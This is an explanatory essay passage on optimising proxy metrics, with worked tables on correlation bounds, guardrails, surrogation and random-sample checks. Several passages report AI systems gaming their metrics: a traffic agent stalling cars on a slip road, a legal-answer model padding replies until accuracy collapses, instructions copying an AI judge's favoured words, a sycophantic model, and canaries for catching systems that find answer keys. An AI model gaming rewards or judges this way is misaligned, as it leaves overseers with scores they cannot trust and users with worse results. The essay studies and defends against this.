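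### Where the metric's errors lie

A limit protects the goal only if it keeps the system away from the metric's errors. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, demonstrates this with a system that has five possible outputs and two alternative metrics:

| Output | How often it appears | Goal | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
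| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Metric A overrates two rare outputs, d and e. Metric B overrates the most common one, a, which is worthless.

Wahi compares a flexible method, which can change the probability of each output separately, with a restricted one. The restricted method has a single setting, which favours outputs towards one end of the list and can be adjusted only up to a limit. It roughly represents editing a model's instructions instead of retraining the model. The table shows the average result on the goal. Wahi didn't include quantilisation, but its result in the last row can be calculated from the same inputs, as can the flexible method's final result on metric B.

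| | Using metric A | Using metric B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Flexible method, at its peak | 0.67 | 0.31 (at the start) |
| Flexible method, at the end | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Restricted method, at the end | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.69 | 0 |

With metric A, the restriction helps because the dial can't turn far enough to make output e appear more than 11% of the time. With metric B, the bad output already appears half the time, so a small movement makes it dominate, and the restricted method ends up slightly worse than the flexible one. Quantilisation fails completely because output a fills the entire top 10%. Its guarantee doesn't help, since ordinary behaviour was already bad half the time.

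Checking ordinary outputs would have revealed the problem with metric B before any optimisation. Across those outputs, its correlation with the goal is −0.43, compared with 0.93 for metric A. But a high correlation isn't enough, as in the earlier example with three outputs. Using metric A to pick the best output from a very large sample lowers the result to 0.10.

### What a correlation can guarantee

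In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) worked out how much protection a correlation gives when nothing else is known about the metric's errors. The protection depends on how far the system moves from its ordinary behaviour, which they measure with the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². This is each option's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the new behaviour, minus 1. Choosing at random from the top 10% makes each remaining option ten times as likely, so χ² is 9.

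Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, then calculated the exact worst case. Suppose optimisation raises the metric by *m* standard deviations, and the metric had a correlation of *r* with the goal in ordinary behaviour. The goal then rises by at least

*rm* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *m*²)

standard deviations, and a negative result means that it could fall. The first term is the improvement that normal, independent errors would give. The second is the most that the errors could take away. For a metric with a normal distribution and a correlation of 0.9, choosing at random among the top scorers gives these results:

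| Options kept | Rise in the metric | Rise in the goal with normal errors | Rise in the goal in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.58 | 0.52 |
| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.86 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | −1.78 |

The guaranteed improvement is largest when selecting around the top fifth and disappears at around the top 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, no cutoff guarantees an improvement. These figures are pessimistic, since real errors are rarely arranged in the most damaging way, but they show that a correlation guarantees little under strong selection.

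Both teams turned their formulas into training methods that penalise a system for reaching situations that rarely arise from ordinary behaviour. One test used a traffic simulation in which the metric rewarded speed and the goal was a short commute. A system that exploited this metric made cars wait on the slip road indefinitely, which kept traffic on the main road moving. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the penalty is large.

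Liu and colleagues trained their systems to do well under the least favourable goal that still had the assumed correlation with the metric. They compared this with Laidlaw and colleagues' method on five tasks, including traffic control, pandemic policy and chatbot training. The new method did better in the worst case and about as well on the true goal. The worst-case result partly follows from the design, because the new method maximises worst-case performance. The result on the true goal is more encouraging than it sounds, because the older method's assumed correlation was tuned using the true goal, which a real developer couldn't observe.

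Developers still have to choose which correlation to assume, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to do so. They used values from 0.3 to 0.9. A correlation in ordinary behaviour also gives no information about situations that never arise in ordinary behaviour, where there is no limit to how bad the worst case can be. In theory the penalty keeps a system out of those situations, but some of the trained systems entered them anyway because the program that estimated the penalty was inaccurate there.

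### Guardrails and composite scores

In the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues also tested combining several reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly. Wahi warns that a panel of judges can share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers. Extra metrics are more useful if they fail in different ways.

Schultzberg says Spotify's experiments combine *success metrics*, which a team is trying to improve, with *guardrail metrics*, which must not get worse. A company can instead merge several metrics into a composite, as Bing did with revenue and sessions per user. Microsoft describes the best-known kind, the "overall evaluation criterion", as a proxy for the health of the product, its users and the business.

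An obvious objection is that a weighted sum of metrics is just another metric. That is true, and a program that maximises a composite will exploit whichever part is easiest to raise. A guardrail works differently, because no gain elsewhere can make up for breaking it. Suppose the broadband company also records how many customers ring back within a week. Its composite is calls per hour minus a tenth of that percentage:

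| Script | Calls per hour | Customers who ring back | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current script | 8 | 20% | 6.0 |
| Shorter greeting | 9 | 19% | 7.1 |
| Four-minute limit | 14 | 50% | 9.0 |

The four-minute limit scores highest on the composite. If a guardrail rejects any script with more than 20% of customers ringing back, the shorter greeting wins. Doubling the weight on repeat calls would also put the shorter greeting first, by 5.2 to 4.0. But with that weight, a script that handled 17 calls an hour and had half the customers ringing back would score 7.0 and win.

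Guardrails can miss slow damage. If a test can detect only a rise of one percentage point or more in repeat calls, ten successive changes that each add half a point could all pass, raising repeat calls by five points in total. Comparing each new script with a fixed level, instead of with the previous script, makes the total rise easier to detect. Adding more guardrails also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent guardrails, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless change has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. And as in the example of 100 units of staff time, pressure to improve the metric can still draw effort away from anything that nobody measures.

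### Keeping the measures separate

Thomas and Uminsky propose that organisations use a "slate" of metrics and avoid combining them into one score. They also suggest collecting qualitative accounts, such as interviews with users, and involving the people a system affects from the time its designers choose the metrics. They later added audits by outsiders (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022).

One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses only on billable hours and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work, client service and mentoring. The idea is that seven measures are harder to game at once than one. But a bonus is a single sum, so somebody still has to weigh the seven against each other. If the firm publishes fixed weights, it is again using a single metric, a composite of the seven. If partners use their judgement, the system will be harder to game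 but also harder for lawyers to predict or challenge.

Software still needs a single number to maximise, so a slate of metrics is more useful to the people who decide whether to keep the software running. For them, interviews have an advantage over any set of metrics, because users can mention problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's expert testers did something similar when they felt that the sycophantic model was slightly off. Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, but their evidence is mainly cases in which metrics failed. They don't test whether organisations that follow the framework do better.

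When a company doesn't combine its measures, its managers also have to resolve the conflicts between them. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* describes managers at medical-device companies who had to reconcile competing demands on cost, quality and service. How a company presents its metrics, including the values it attaches to them, can strongly influence what its managers choose. Manheim accepts that metrics can't solve every problem, but recommends rethinking what a metric is for before abandoning it. For instance, a call centre could stop basing bonuses on call times but still use the times to spot an agent who needs help.

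### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Managers sometimes start treating a measure as the goal. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this *surrogation* in *Lost in Translation* (2012). It differs from gaming, where people know that they are raising the score without serving the goal. The American bank Wells Fargo probably had both. It measured long-term customer relationships by how many products it sold to each customer, and pressed staff to sell more. Staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Managers may have come to see sales as relationships, which would be surrogation, but employees who invented accounts were gaming the measure.

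In two experiments, Choi and colleagues found that surrogation was less common when managers' pay depended on several measures of a strategy than when it depended on one. This supports using a slate of measures, though doing so reduced surrogation without eliminating it. A later paper, *Surrogation*, found that managers can mistake a measure for the goal merely because the measure exists, even if it doesn't affect their pay. It also found support for the theory that treating a measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. Adding measures to a dashboard could therefore give managers more measures to mistake for the goal.

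In an experiment on product innovation, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that flexible measurement systems reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and an investment meant giving something else up. Managers who chose the strategy themselves also seem less prone to surrogation, but merely discussing the strategy doesn't seem to help.

### Checking a random sample

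None of these methods shows whether the goal is still improving. The most direct way to find out is to measure the goal on a random sample of cases, even if measuring every case is too expensive. Thomas and Uminsky cite figures from Bevan and Hood on English emergency departments. Official figures once showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. Patients may misremember, or count their wait from when they joined the queue outside, but a 21-point gap is large enough to justify investigating.

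Suppose the broadband company now trains software to raise the share of calls that agents record as fixed. Every two weeks an engineer also tests the lines of 400 customers, chosen at random from everyone who called:

| Week | Recorded as fixed | Working when tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 2 | 76% | 71% | 5 points |
| 4 | 81% | 73% | 8 points |
| 6 | 86% | 72% | 14 points |
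| 8 | 90% | 66% | 24 points |

By week 8 the metric has risen by 20 points, but customers are no better off than at the start. Random variation could easily change the share of working lines by six points between two samples of 400, so in week 6 nobody could tell whether the fall from 73% to 72% was real. The gap between the metric and the share of working lines gives an earlier warning. The engineer can compare each customer's record with that customer's line, which cancels much of the variation, so an increase in the gap from 4 points to 14 is clearly more than chance.

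A company has to keep the test results out of the software's training, for the same reason that Kaggle hides its final data from contestants. Wahi points out that even overall results can leak information if people use them repeatedly to choose between versions, so a company that has done this needs a fresh sample for the final check.

The check also needs a different judge from the one used in training, or it will repeat OpenAI's mistake with its sycophantic model. In one of Wahi's examples, an AI judge approved 23.1% of a model's explanations before a change to the model's instructions and 80.0% after it. The new instructions had copied vocabulary the judge tended to approve. The share of the model's reported defects that were real didn't improve.

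A direct measure can still hide a failure. *Better Call Reward* trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a metric that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. The researchers recorded whether the answers were correct but did not use this in training. The metric rose from −0.5 to 1.7, but in a separate test the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because its replies grew so long that they reached the length limit before the final answer.

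The correctness score tracked during training hardly moved. It gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. Calculated from the test figures, this score would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.04. Before relying on a direct measure, a company should work out what score the system would get if it failed in an obvious way, such as by giving no answer.

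Wahi also describes *canaries*, test questions with a deliberately inappropriate answer in the answer key. Ordinary reasoning shouldn't lead to that answer, so a system that gives it may have found the key. The system may also have given that answer by chance, so the match should be investigated before anyone concludes that it found the key.

### When to stop

The company should worry when the gap widens and the goal has stopped improving, as in week 6. It could then pause the training and test 1,600 customers instead of 400, which would halve the random variation. A widening gap alone isn't a reason to stop, because selection raises the metric by more than the goal even with harmless normal errors. Between weeks 0 and 2, the gap grew by a point while five more customers in every hundred got a working line.

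By week 8, the share of working lines has dropped seven points from its highest level, slightly more than chance would usually explain. But the highest of several samples probably overstates the true share a little, and a company that tests every two weeks will sometimes see a fall this large when nothing is wrong. If the harm is easy to undo, the company can go back to the week 4 script for a random half of its callers and compare the two groups. If the harm is serious or permanent, it should withdraw the new script before running the comparison.

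Random samples often miss rare disasters. If a script ruins the router of one customer in 1,000, a random sample of 400 customers has a 67% chance of including no such case. A single confirmed case should therefore be enough to stop the script, even if the averages look good. The company should set these rules, and decide who can enforce them, before training starts, because by week 8 the team will have a metric at 90% and a strong reason to doubt the engineer.
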